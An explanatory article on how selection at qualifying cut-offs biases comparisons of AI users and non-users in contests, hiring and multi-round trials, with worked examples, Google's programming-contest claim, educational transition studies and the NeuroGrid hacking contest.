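# Selection bias from staged competitions in evaluations of AI-assisted performance

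## Staged competitions and what they are used to show about AI

In a staged competition, only some of the people who start reach the final stage. Hacking and programming contests with a qualifying round work this way, as do most hiring processes and those scientific trials in which participants must finish one task before trying the next. Using artificial intelligence (AI) may affect who gets through. Selection bias from staged competitions is the error of comparing AI users with others among those who got through and taking the difference for the effect of AI. The results can still look like good evidence of AI's effect on human performance because they come from real people with something at stake, some using AI and some not.

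Suppose a security firm holds an online hacking contest that 2,000 people enter. The best 100 go to a final, and the firm later publishes a summary with the line "among the finalists, those who used AI did no better". This may be true of those 100 people, but it doesn't show that AI is of little use in hacking contests, which is how most readers will take it. AI could have helped everyone who used it, in both rounds, and the statement would still be true if the people who reached the final without AI were strong enough to make up the difference.

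### Entry, score, cut-off, outcome

The contest, the hiring process and the trial with ordered tasks have the same structure. People enter and get a score, a rule sets a cut-off based on the scores, and only those above it have a later outcome.

| | Who enters | Score | Cut-off | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest with a qualifier | Everyone who registers and plays | Points in the online round | The best 100 | Result in the final |
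| Hiring | Applicants | Mark on a screening test | Job offer | Performance in the job |
| Trial with ordered tasks | Recruited participants | Work on the first task | Finishing it | Success at the next task |

An entrant is anyone who starts the first stage, and a finalist is an entrant who reaches the last one. Advancement means moving from one stage to the next under the competition's rule.

A contestant who misses the cut has no result in the final, whereas a patient who drops out of a medical study still has a state of health, even if nobody records it. The effect of AI on all entrants' results in the final therefore makes sense only if we imagine a final open to everyone. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) are wary of some imagined situations like this. One example is a study of Alzheimer's disease that imagines a world where nobody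 dies of another cause first, which no treatment a doctor could give would bring about. An open final is less of a problem because organisers could hold one.

### Uplift, access and use

Uplift is the difference that AI access makes to a person's performance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run, or were running, experiments to measure it, in fields from biosecurity to law. Such experiments are based on the potential outcomes framework, in which *Y*(1) is the result a given person would get with AI access and *Y*(0) is the result the same person would get in the same contest without it. That person's uplift is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), and average uplift is the mean of this difference over a stated group, such as all entrants or all finalists.

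Nobody can observe the same person's performance both with and without AI access, because each person either has access or lacks it. Every estimate of uplift therefore uses other people as stand-ins, and its accuracy depends on how comparable they are. The difference can also be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because not every study finds that AI access improves performance.

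Comparisons of performance with and without AI also need to define the "without" condition. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so any estimate of what Copilot adds depends on which older tools the comparison group still has.

AI access is the permission or the means to use AI, and the rules of a contest or the people running a study assign it. AI use is what a participant does with AI, usually by choice, and the firm's statement about its finalists concerns use. Access doesn't determine use. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among complete novices, because they would not know what to do with the tool. Another expected a good deal of cheating when a study allows participants to use the internet but forbids AI. An experimenter can assign access at random, but can't use random assignment to make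 people use a tool well, or at all.

### The diagram of a contest

In a causal diagram, each node represents a variable and each arrow represents a direct causal effect. Hernán and colleagues also require that the diagram include every common cause of any two variables in it, and that no chain of arrows lead back to where it started. Four nodes are enough to represent a simple contest.

```
 skill  ------->  advancement  <-------  AI use
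   |                                       |
   |                                       |
   +---------->  final result  <- - - - - -+
                               (perhaps)
```

Skill here means the ability a participant had before the contest began. It helps people advance and helps them again in the final. AI use also helps people advance. The broken arrow represents an effect of AI use in the final, which may not exist because the rules may forbid AI or the problems may be of a kind where AI doesn't help. Leaving out an arrow between skill and AI use means assuming, for now, that strong and weak contestants are equally likely to use AI.

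Advancement is a collider in this diagram, meaning a variable with two or more causes, so called because the arrowheads collide there. Skill and AI use are unrelated among all entrants but generally related among finalists. If points from skill and points from AI add up to one score, an entrant who advanced without AI had to get enough points elsewhere, most likely from skill, while one who advanced with AI may have needed less skill. Finalists who didn't use AI will therefore tend to be more skilled than those who did, even though using AI didn't change anyone's skill.

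Skill also affects performance in the final, and the non-users there are more skilled on average. If the broken arrow is absent, AI has no effect in the final, but AI users will still do worse on average and AI will look harmful. If the arrow is present, the comparison mixes the help AI gives with the lower skill of the people who used it to reach the final. The difference between the groups can then be positive, negative or near zero, and a difference near zero would match the firm's "no better".

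A bigger contest would not remove this bias. Chance associations shrink as the number of people grows, but Hernán and colleagues point out that associations produced by the causal structure remain however large the sample. Their size depends on the strength of the causal effects, which the causal diagram does not show.

This kind of selection bias was known long before AI. Berkson (1946) described it in medical records in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy* (Snoep, Morabia and colleagues, 2014) summarises his point that two diseases that are independent in the general population may appear associated in studies of hospital patients. *Why Entanglement?* (Price and Wharton, 2023) credits the economist A. C. Pigou with noticing the effect as early as 1911, and simplifies Berkson's case to a single ward where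 every patient has virus A or virus B, the only two infections that lead to admission. Any patient without A must therefore have B, but a vaccine against A would not give anyone B.

In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and, separately, Peter Spirtes and colleagues worked out the structure using diagrams. Hernán and colleagues then used such diagrams to argue that many biases epidemiologists had treated separately, including volunteer bias and the loss of patients during a study, come from conditioning on a common effect. The standard account in sociology is Elwert and Winship's *Endogenous Selection Bias* (2014), which uses an example that is more like a contest than a hospital ward is. If talent and beauty each help an actor succeed in Hollywood, then a successful actor who is not beautiful is probably talented, even if the two traits are unrelated in the general population.

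### Three ways of conditioning on advancement

A collider causes bias only when an analyst conditions on it, which means restricting the analysis to a group, splitting it by group, or adjusting for group membership.

The security firm used restriction, meaning it looked only at finalists and ignored the other 1,900 people. Subgrouping keeps everyone but compares AI users with non-users separately among those who advanced and those who did not. This is possible when a later outcome is measured for all entrants, such as a test that everyone takes a month afterwards. Adjustment means including "stage reached" in a regression as a control variable.

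Adjustment is the easiest of these to overlook because it looks like careful analysis. A reviewer who sees that AI users got further in the contest may ask the analyst to "control for" that. The regression then compares people who reached the same stage, as subgrouping does. Hernán and colleagues treat stratification, matching and regression adjustment alike in this respect. The glossary of *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* uses "conditioning" instead of "controlling for" and "adjusting for" because those phrases can suggest a misleading reading of the model.

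The same bias can arise less visibly when people are selected on a consequence of advancing in a competition. In one diagram by Hernán and colleagues, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease, which leads doctors to prescribe a diuretic. Looking only at people who take the diuretic makes the gene and smoking appear related, just as looking only at heart patients does. A recruiter who surveys only people with "finalist" on their CVs faces the same problem, even if the questionnaire doesn't mention advancement.

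### Confounding, entry and advancement

Real contests have two complications that the diagram left out, and people often call all of them "selection bias". Hernán and colleagues remark that statisticians and economists sometimes say "selection bias" where epidemiologists would say "confounding". The causes matter more than the labels because a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another.

Confounding arises when AI use and the result share a cause. Suppose that skilled people choose AI more often, perhaps because they follow new tools more closely. Skill then affects both AI use and the result, so AI users will outscore the others even if AI is worthless. If mainly weaker contestants use AI, the error runs the other way. Practice with AI can also confound the comparison, and Paskov and colleagues list differences in AI literacy, meaning how proficiently people use these systems, as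 a possible confounder. Confounding is present among all entrants from the start of the contest, even if no cut-off is applied.

Selection into entry means that entrants are not a random draw from programmers or job-seekers, so uplift measured on them may not carry over to anyone else. Paskov and colleagues report a study of legal work that recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. The uplift among the students could be real and still differ from the uplift at a law firm. This can happen even if AI does not influence who enters. *Selection Bias Without Colliders* (2017) makes the general point that selecting people on something that predicts the outcome but is unrelated to the exposure can also bias the result when the exposure has a real effect.

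Entry can also be a collider. If weaker programmers sign up only when they can use AI, while strong ones sign up regardless, skill and AI use are spuriously linked from the first day. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) treat selection into a study and later loss of participants as the same kind of problem.

Selection by advancement happens after entry, at the cut-off, and it is the problem in the diagram.

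Random assignment solves some of these problems but not all of them. Suppose the organisers draw lots among the entrants and give half of them access to AI. The draw is unrelated to skill, so it removes confounding by skill. It also removes the spurious link that can arise at entry, provided that people sign up before the draw, though it remains uncertain whether entrants resemble other people. Selection by advancement remains because the cut-off comes after the draw. The two halves start with the same mix of skill, but access to AI makes it easier for one of them to pass the cut-off.

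Hernán and colleagues point out that randomised medical trials are open to selection bias whenever patients leave after randomisation. In their example, a drug has no effect on the disease but causes side effects that lead some patients to quit, and sicker patients also tend to quit. A treated patient who stays despite side effects is therefore likely to be one of the healthier ones, so the drug appears to protect people. In a contest, AI keeps in people who would otherwise have been eliminated, so the bias tends to run the other way and make AI look less useful than it is. Contest organisers also remove people on purpose, based on the ability that will count in the final, whereas doctors running a trial try to stop patients from leaving.

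This matters for research on AI because its better studies rely on randomisation. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised trials. If a trial has several steps and the analyst looks at a later step only among people who passed the earlier ones, the original random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

Potential outcomes make it possible to write down exactly what the comparison among finalists then measures. Advancement has potential values just as the final result does. Let *C*(1) = 1 if an entrant would advance with AI access, and *C*(0) = 1 if the same entrant would advance without it. With access drawn by lot, and in a large enough contest, the gap between the two groups of finalists is:

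- the mean of *Y*(1) among entrants with *C*(1) = 1,
- minus the mean of *Y*(0) among entrants with *C*(0) = 1.

Uplift requires one group of people in both lines. Here there are two, and they coincide only if AI changes nobody's advancement.

Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, call a quantity of this kind the net treatment difference. Organisers can use it to estimate how the standard of their final would change if they gave every entrant AI from the first round, which includes the effect of newcomers replacing other contestants in the final. A contestant who wants to know whether AI would improve her own result in the final needs a different quantity.

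## How selecting those who advance creates or hides an effect

A hypothetical contest can show how large the error gets, because its true effect is known by assumption. Suppose 400 people enter, half skilled and half unskilled. The organisers toss a coin for each entrant to decide who gets AI access, and everyone who gets it uses it. On average, this produces four groups of 100. The coin toss rules out confounding, so any false difference between entrants with and without AI must come from the cut-off.

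In the first round, AI raises a skilled entrant's chance of advancing from 0.6 to 0.8 and an unskilled entrant's from 0.1 to 0.4. AI has no effect in the final, where a skilled finalist has a 0.5 chance of success and an unskilled one has a 0.1 chance.

| | Entrants | Chance of advancing | Finalists | Chance of success in the final | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with AI | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
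| Unskilled, with AI | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Skilled, without AI | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Unskilled, without AI | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the AI group, 44 of 120 finalists succeed (36.7%), compared with 31 of the 70 other finalists (44.3%). Comparing only finalists makes the AI group look worse by 7.6 percentage points, even though giving a finalist AI or taking it away would not change that person's chances.

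The gap arises because a smaller share of the finalists with AI are skilled. Two thirds of them are (80 of 120), compared with six sevenths of the finalists without AI (60 of 70). AI brought 50 more people into the final, and 30 of them were unskilled. The difference in the share of skilled people is 19 percentage points, and skill raises the chance of success in the final by 0.4, so the gap is 0.4 × 19, or 7.6 points.

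The same arithmetic can hide a real effect. If AI raised every finalist's chance of success by 7.6 points, the two groups of finalists would succeed equally often and AI would appear to have no effect. If it raised their chances by 5 points, AI would appear harmful.

Among all entrants, the result is reversed. Of the 200 people with AI, 44 (22.0%) succeed in the final, compared with 31 (15.5%) of the 200 without it. Entrants who never reached the final count as not succeeding there. This comparison is fair because the coin toss made the two groups alike, and it shows that AI access improved people's chances in the contest as a whole. All of that improvement came from the first round. An organiser could publish either pair of percentages without miscounting.

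The first pair doesn't show that a finalist who used AI should have done without it. The people who reached the final without AI were skilled, and an unskilled finalist who had entered without it would most likely have been eliminated in the first round.

### The advancement rule decides the sign

Whether a cut-off makes AI look worse than it is depends on whom AI helps to advance. Two other sets of chances of advancing show this. Everything else about the contest stays the same, and AI still has no effect in the final.

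| Chance of advancing: skilled with AI, skilled without, unskilled with AI, unskilled without | AI multiplies the skilled entrants' chance by | AI multiplies the unskilled entrants' chance by | Skilled share of finalists, with AI and without | Success in the final, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.33 | 4 | 66.7% and 85.7% | 36.7% and 44.3% |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 80.0% and 80.0% | 42.0% and 42.0% |
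| 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.67 | 1 | 88.9% and 75.0% | 45.6% and 40.0% |

In the first row, AI quadruples unskilled entrants' chances of advancing but raises skilled entrants' chances by only a third, so unskilled people are over-represented among the finalists who had AI. In the second row, AI doubles everyone's chances, so the finalists with and without AI have the same mix of skilled and unskilled people, and the comparison in the final correctly shows no effect. In the third row, AI helps only skilled entrants to advance, so the finalists with AI are more skilled, and AI appears to raise success in the final by 5.6 points even though it has no effect there.

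The first row fits a contest in which AI supplies basic knowledge that strong entrants already have. The third fits one in which people need to know the field to get anything useful out of the tool, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested. An organiser often won't know which is closer to the truth, and so can't tell in which direction the comparison among finalists is wrong.

*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) gives a general rule for the sign of the association between skill and AI among finalists when each variable has two values. The rule multiplies the chance of advancing for skilled entrants with AI by the chance for unskilled entrants without it, then subtracts the product of the chances for the other two groups. The association has the same sign as the result. For the three rows, the results are −0.16,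 0 and +0.05.

Bias depends on the ratio by which AI changes people's chances, so a difference in percentage points can mislead. In the second row, AI adds 40 points to a skilled entrant's chance and only 10 to an unskilled entrant's, yet there is no bias. There would be bias if AI added 20 points to both, say from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.1 to 0.3.

The condition for no bias of this kind also holds for any number of skill levels. The chance of advancing has to be a product of one factor that depends only on skill, *f*(*s*), and another that depends only on AI, *g*(*a*):

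```
P(advance | skill s, AI a)  =  f(s) × g(a)
```

Among finalists with AI, the share at a given skill level equals that level's share among entrants times *f*(*s*) × *g*(*a*), divided by the sum of the same product over all skill levels. The factor *g*(*a*) appears in every term, so it cancels, and finalists with and without AI have the same mix of skill. If AI helps in the final, the difference between the two groups there is its average effect on people with that mix. Finalists are more skilled than entrants in general, so this average may differ from the one for all entrants. "Skill" also has to include everything that carries over from the first round to the last, such as stamina and familiarity with the format.

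In *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) express the same condition in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Any departure from the product rule appears as an interaction term in that sum, and they prove that the bias in several common regression models is proportional to this term. In the first contest, the odds that a finalist is skilled are 2 to 1 with AI and 6 to 1 without it. The ratio of those odds is one third, so the interaction is the logarithm of one third.

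Few contests with a cut-off can exactly satisfy the product condition, which requires AI to multiply every entrant's chance of advancing by the same factor. If AI doubles that chance, for example, no entrant can have more than a 50% chance without AI, because doubling it would give a probability above 100%. A contest whose best entrants almost always advance with or without AI therefore violates the condition if AI improves anyone else's chance.

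The condition also prevents bias only in the comparison among finalists. Nguyen and colleagues show that when skill and AI both help people advance, the two must be negatively associated among the finalists, among the eliminated, or in both groups. In the second contest, the association exists only among the eliminated, where 20% of those with AI are skilled, compared with 40% of those without. Suppose all 400 entrants take a test a month later, with the same chances of success as in the final and no effect of AI. Comparing the 200 people with AI to the 200 without would correctly show no difference. But a linear regression that adjusts for the stage each person reached would make AI appear to lower the success rate by about 5 percentage points.

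Positive bias appears in a hospital example that Nguyen and colleagues adapt from Berkson. Diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder are unrelated in a population of ten million, so the odds ratio between them is 1, but among hospital patients it rises to 1.504. People with both diseases are more likely to enter the sample than the product rule predicts from each disease separately.

Gkatzionis and colleagues tested the condition on real data from a long-running study in the west of England, which recruited pregnant women and then followed their children. A child's sex is settled at conception, so it is almost certainly unrelated to the mother's education. Among all families in the study, the two showed no clear association (a coefficient of −0.018 on the log-odds scale). When the children were 20, only 22.0% of the males and 35.9% of the females returned a questionnaire. Among those who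 did, the coefficient for the mother's education was 0.116, with a *p*-value of about 0.00002. This shift of 0.134 nearly matched the estimated interaction between education and sex in their effect on who responded, which was 0.133.

Gkatzionis and colleagues examined six of the mothers' traits, and all six predicted who returned the questionnaire, as did the child's sex. But they saw evidence of bias for only two, education and smoking. Knowing that two factors both affect who remains is therefore not enough to conclude that the comparison among those who remain is badly wrong.

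### Scores with a cut-off

Most contests rank people by a score, and skill comes in degrees. Let each entrant's first-round score be

```
score  =  skill + b × AI + noise
```

where AI is 1 for people with access and 0 for the others. Skill follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 among all entrants, so one unit of skill is one standard deviation. Noise is also normal with mean 0 and has variance *v*. It includes luck on the day and anything else in the first score that has no bearing on the final. AI is worth *b* points to everyone. Entrants advance if their score is above a cut-off *c*.

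An entrant without AI advances if skill plus noise exceeds *c*, and an entrant with AI advances if the sum exceeds *c* − *b*. AI therefore has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by *b*, and the task is to find the mean skill of entrants whose skill plus noise exceeds a given cutoff, *k*.

The sum of skill and noise is itself normal, with variance 1 + *v* and standard deviation τ = √(1 + *v*). The truncated-normal formula gives the mean of such a variable among the cases above *k*:

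```
mean of the sum, given that it exceeds k  =  τ × h(k/τ)

h(z)  =  φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))
```

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and 1 − Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve's area that lies above *z*. Only part of a high sum is due to skill. On average, skill accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + *v*) of it, since that is skill's share of the variance. Multiplying the two expressions gives

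```
mean skill of those who clear the bar  =  h(k/τ) / τ
```

Now suppose noise has the same variance as skill (*v* = 1, so τ is about 1.414), and *b* and *c* are both 1. For people with AI, the bar is 0. Half of them clear it, and those who do have a mean skill of *h*(0)/τ = 0.798/1.414, or about 0.56. For people without AI, the bar is 1. About 24% of them clear it, and those who do have a mean skill of *h*(0.707)/τ = 1.296/1.414, or about 0.92.

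The finalists with AI are thus less skilled than those without it by 0.35 on average, roughly a third of a standard deviation. If results in the final are the sum of skill, new luck and any benefit from AI, a true benefit of 0.35 would appear as no difference between the groups, and a benefit of 0.2 would appear as a harm of 0.15. If AI added a full point in the final, as it did in the first round, the measured benefit would be only about 0.65.

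A stricter cut-off widens the gap. These figures keep *b* and *v* at 1, and the gaps come from unrounded values.

| Cut-off | Advance with AI | Advance without AI | Mean skill of finalists with AI | Mean skill of finalists without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 50% | 24% | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 24% | 8% | 0.92 | 1.32 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 8% | 2% | 1.32 | 1.75 | 0.43 |

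If half of the entrants have AI, just under 5% of all entrants advance at a cut-off of 3. That is about as strict as the security firm's contest, which took 100 of its 2,000 entrants. Gkatzionis and colleagues simulated several selection rules, varying the share of people selected from 90% down to 10%, and also found that the bias grew as the share shrank.

More noise in the first round narrows the gap. With the cut-off back at 1, the gap is 0.73 if the first round measures skill perfectly (*v* = 0), 0.35 if the noise has the same variance as skill, and 0.14 if it has four times the variance. A noisy first round picks finalists partly by luck, which is the same for people with and without AI. A pure lottery would produce no gap. Organisers who make the first round a more accurate measure of skill will therefore make this bias worse.

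The gap in this model stays below *b*/(1 + *v*) however strict the cut-off is, because *h* never rises faster than its argument. When *b* and *v* are both 1, the limit is 0.5. Someone who can roughly estimate how many points AI added in the first round, and how well that round measured skill, can use this limit to check whether the bias could be large enough to matter.

In the model, AI always looks worse than it is, as it did in the first of the three two-type contests and for the same reason. At a cut-off of 1, AI roughly triples the chance of advancing for someone of average skill, from 16% to 50%, but raises it only from 84% to 98% for someone two standard deviations above average. Adding points to a score multiplies the chances of weaker entrants more than those of stronger ones. The false benefit seen in the third contest would appear only if AI added enough extra points for skilled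 people to outweigh this effect.

### How large the bias is likely to be

Epidemiologists have long debated how much this kind of bias matters in practice, and some researchers consider it usually small, according to *Collider stratification bias II*. The paper also reports a finding by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland that the bias can be as large as ordinary confounding when the exposure and the outcome both directly affect the variable the analyst conditions on. The bias tends to be smaller when one of those links is indirect. In a contest, the link between the outcome and selection is always indirect, because a result in the final can't affect who got there and the two are connected only through skill.

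In simulations from *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox*, a study of prostate cancer, the bias was large only when three effects were all strong. Applied to a contest, this means that AI and skill must both strongly affect who advances, and skill must also strongly affect the final result. If any of these effects is weak, the bias shrinks. In the first worked example, if skilled finalists succeeded with chance 0.2 instead of 0.5, the 19-point difference in the share of skilled people would be multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the false harm would fall from 7.6 points to 1.9.

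In medical studies, at least one of the three links is often weak. This is less likely in contests, because organisers design the qualifying round to pick people who will do well in the final. Of the three links, the effect of AI on advancing varies most from contest to contest, and it can also change from round to round.

### Programming contests and job performance at Google

A well-known claim about programmers shows this problem outside a worked example. Success in programming contests takes the place of AI use, Google's hiring process is the cut-off, and job performance is the later outcome.

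Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, said in a lecture called "How Computers Learn" that being a winner of programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". *Berkson's paradox* (2015) and Arpa, who later proposed a talk on the subject for the finals of an international student programming contest, both give this wording. *Being good at programming competitions correlates negatively with being good* (2015) was among the posts that spread the claim that April. Norvig's explanation was that contest winners are used to producing a solution fast and moving on, which may not suit the work.

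People who heard this took it to be about programmers in general, but Google had data only on the programmers it had hired, who were a highly selected group. Norvig himself had described the company's policy of hiring only candidates better than its average employee in *Hiring* (2006).

Commentators soon offered selection as an alternative explanation. *Berkson's paradox* gives an example in which contest ability and job ability each run from 0 to 100, and an institution accepts people whose scores total at least 150. Among those accepted, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.48.

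*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) simulates job applicants whose contest skill and job ability are slightly positively correlated. If the company hires purely on job ability, the correlation among its employees is still positive, at almost 0.2. If it gives contests too much weight in interviews, the correlation among employees turns negative, and reducing that weight makes it positive again. A negative correlation among employees would therefore suggest that the company had overrated contest results when hiring, but it would not show that contest skill makes people worse at the job. According to the post, a company that can observe job ability only through imperfect signs should still give contest results some weight.

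There is some testimony that Google did overrate contest results. Furrow (2017), a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam programming contest, recalls in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* that Google took him on as an intern after a single phone interview. At the time he had a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam. One person's hiring can't establish how much weight Google gave to contests in general, but it fits the explanation.

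Furrow also describes the study behind the remark, and his account gives reasons besides selection to doubt the finding. In the mid-2000s, a team at Google trained a machine-learning model to predict employees' performance from many features, and the feature for participation in programming contests got a negative score. That feature recorded only participation, so the model could not distinguish the winner of a major tournament from someone who had lost in a regional round. If that is right, the study could not have shown anything about winners in particular. The features were also correlated with one another, so the score for any single one had no clear meaning. Furrow says senior engineers heavily criticised the study and the project ended soon afterwards, but he warns that this part is hearsay and based on old memories.

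Norvig later withdrew the claim, writing that the correlation had been present in a small initial data set and disappeared once there were more data. He concluded instead that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some chance correlations and can make up a story about each of them. The selection explanation and his original one, about speed and care, were both plausible stories about a correlation that may have been due to chance.

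The corrected result also describes only people Google had hired, so it doesn't show that contest success is irrelevant to the job. In the simulated company, contest skill and job ability were positively related among applicants. Among employees, the correlation was positive under one hiring rule and negative under another, so some rule between the two would make it zero.

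## Why an AI advantage changes from round to round and toward the top of a ranking

Google's hiring process was a single filter, but many competitions have several rounds, and an organiser can compare AI users with the other competitors in each round. The AI users' advantage can shrink from one round to the next even if AI helps each person as much in the last round as in the first.

### Three rounds with the same chances

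Suppose the 400 entrants from the first worked contest, half of them with AI, play three elimination rounds. The chances of advancing in every round are the same as in that contest's first round (0.8 with AI and 0.6 without it for skilled people, 0.4 and 0.1 for unskilled people). Nobody gains or loses AI between rounds, and luck in one round doesn't affect the next.

| Round | Still in, with AI | Skilled share | Pass rate | Still in, without AI | Skilled share | Pass rate | Ratio of pass rates |
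|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50% | 60.0% | 200 | 50% | 35.0% | 1.71 |
| 2 | 120 | 67% | 66.7% | 70 | 86% | 52.9% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 80 | 80% | 72.0% | 37 | 97% | 58.6% | 1.23 |

AI multiplies a skilled person's chance by 1.33 and an unskilled person's by 4 in all three rounds. The ratios in the last column for rounds 2 and 3 are below both numbers, so they don't describe AI's effect on anyone. A commentator who saw only that column would probably conclude, wrongly, that AI is less useful in the later rounds.

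Part of the fall is real, because the people still in are increasingly skilled and AI makes less proportional difference to skilled people. Two thirds of the 120 people who had AI at the start of round 2 are skilled. If they all lost AI, 43.3% would pass the round, compared with the 66.7% who pass with it, so AI multiplies their pass rate by 1.54. The rest of the fall, from 1.54 to 1.26, comes from comparing them with the people without AI, 86% of whom are skilled. The same calculation for round 3 gives 1.44, compared with the observed 1.23.

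In round 1 the two groups have the same mix of skill, so the overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for the two types and must lie between 1.33 and 4. Once the mixes differ, the overall ratio can fall outside that range. The same problem occurs when the advantage is measured in percentage points. AI adds 20 points to a skilled person's chance and 30 to an unskilled person's, but the gap between the groups falls from 25 points to 13.8 and then 13.4.

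When everyone who entered is counted, AI's cumulative advantage grows with each round, even though its round-by-round advantage shrinks. After one round, 1.71 times as many people remain with AI as without it. This ratio rises to 2.16 after two rounds and 2.65 after three.

The shrinking is also temporary. If the contest continued, the ratio would rise to 1.26 in round 4 and 1.29 in round 5, and then approach 1.33. By then, hardly any unskilled people would remain in either group, so the groups would differ little in skill.

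### School transitions and hazard ratios

Sociologists met this problem when studying schooling. Mare (1977), in *Social Background and School Continuation Decisions*, divided American men's education into six steps, from completing eighth grade to starting graduate study, and analysed each step only among men who had completed the one before. The effect of parents' social and economic position fell sharply from the earliest steps to the latest.

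Mare gave a formal reason to expect this. Family background affects schooling partly through ability, and students with less ability tend to drop out. A boy from a poor family who gets far in school is therefore likely to be unusually able, so background and ability are less closely related among the students who remain. Mare checked this in a 1964 survey of veterans that included their scores on a military aptitude test. Among all the men, each extra grade of a father's schooling was associated with a son's score 1.05 percentile points higher. The figure was 0.71 among high-school graduates and 0.45 among college graduates, though the last estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 248 men.

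AI assistance in a contest plays the same role as a well-off family does in schooling, and attrition works the same way in both. But family background is already related to ability when children enter school, whereas AI assigned by coin toss is unrelated to skill when the contest begins.

Other researchers found the declining pattern in many societies and proposed social theories to explain it. In *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, Cameron and Heckman (1998) objected that the usual interpretation depends on arbitrary assumptions about how unobserved traits are distributed. They accounted for the same data with a different model that has fewer parameters. "Dynamic" in their title refers to selection that builds up from one step to the next.

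In *Selection Bias in Educational Transition Models*, Holm and Jæger (2008) used data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and the Netherlands to try to determine whether the effect of family background declines or stays constant across educational transitions. Without assumptions about distributions, the data fit both possibilities equally well. When they pooled three of the countries, assumed a bell-shaped distribution and used the countries' different pass rates to help separate selection from the true effect, they found that the effect was largely constant.

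Selection can also bias estimates in the other direction. The regressions common in this field measure an effect relative to the unexplained variation among the people in the analysis. People who survive a selection are more alike in unobserved ways, so an unchanged effect looks larger among them. Anyone who runs a separate regression for each round of a contest faces both biases and can't tell from the coefficients alone how AI's effect changed.

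In medicine the debate concerns the hazard ratio, which compares how fast two groups have an event, such as a heart attack, among people who haven't had it yet. Hernán (2010), in *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*, warned that including only these people builds in a selection bias. His example was a randomised trial of hormone therapy in which the ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years, as if a harmful treatment had become protective. If the treatment causes events, the most susceptible people in the treated group have theirs early, and those left are hardier than those left in the other group. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* adds that, even in a randomised trial, an overall hazard ratio may lie outside the range of the subgroup ratios, much as 1.26 and 1.23 lie below 1.33.

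Selection alone may not explain so large a fall. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, point out that the 95% confidence interval for the figure of 0.70 ran from 0.42 to 1.14, so it doesn't establish protection. In their simulations, the bias was large only when a hidden trait multiplied people's risk by 15 or more, which they consider almost unheard of. When the trait multiplied risk by five or less, the yearly estimates were off by less than 40% on a logarithmic scale. In some of the extreme scenarios, the ratio fell and later rose again, as it does in the five-round contest.

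In their results, the bias tended to be small when few participants had an event, and it never exceeded 18% in the yearly estimates when fewer than 15% of participants had one. In a contest the event is elimination, which happens to most entrants, so these results are less reassuring for contests than for medicine.

### The NeuroGrid contest

Even a contest without elimination rounds can produce the same problem if someone divides its final ranking into tiers. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, did this with NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest it ran in November 2025. Teams had to find hidden strings of text, called flags, in 36 challenges. 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI teams registered, and the company analysed the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge.

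Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, found that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. The ratio falls to 2.84 in the top 25%, 2.3 in the top 10% and 1.69 in the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. The report treats "all teams" as representing early-career staff, the top 25% as mid-career staff and the top 5% as the elite. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* repeats the conclusion that the advantage narrowed "as skill level increased".

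Teams in NeuroGrid, which the report calls a controlled comparison, faced the same challenges but chose their own group. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes the AI contest as a separate event with $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams. 0ca came fifth, with an agent that could already play in Hack The Box contests and needed only some adapting. People who can build such an agent are unlikely to be typical entrants. diemoeve, in *Neurogrid CTF*, reports finishing in the top four of the human-only event while playing alone, so a "team" could be one person. The ratio of 3.2 therefore mixes any effect of AI with differences between the people who entered the two events.

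It is also unclear how much human work contributed to the AI teams' results. According to the report, people oversaw the agents. 0ca mostly launched agents and encouraged them when they gave up, but also solved five challenges more interactively with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. A security manager can't use results from a group that includes nearly autonomous agents to determine what AI would add to an existing analyst's work.

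### What the published figures count

The headline figures use different teams and different calculations.

| Figure | Teams included | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times the solve rate | All that attempted a challenge | Ratio of solve rates for each challenge, then the mean of the 36 ratios |
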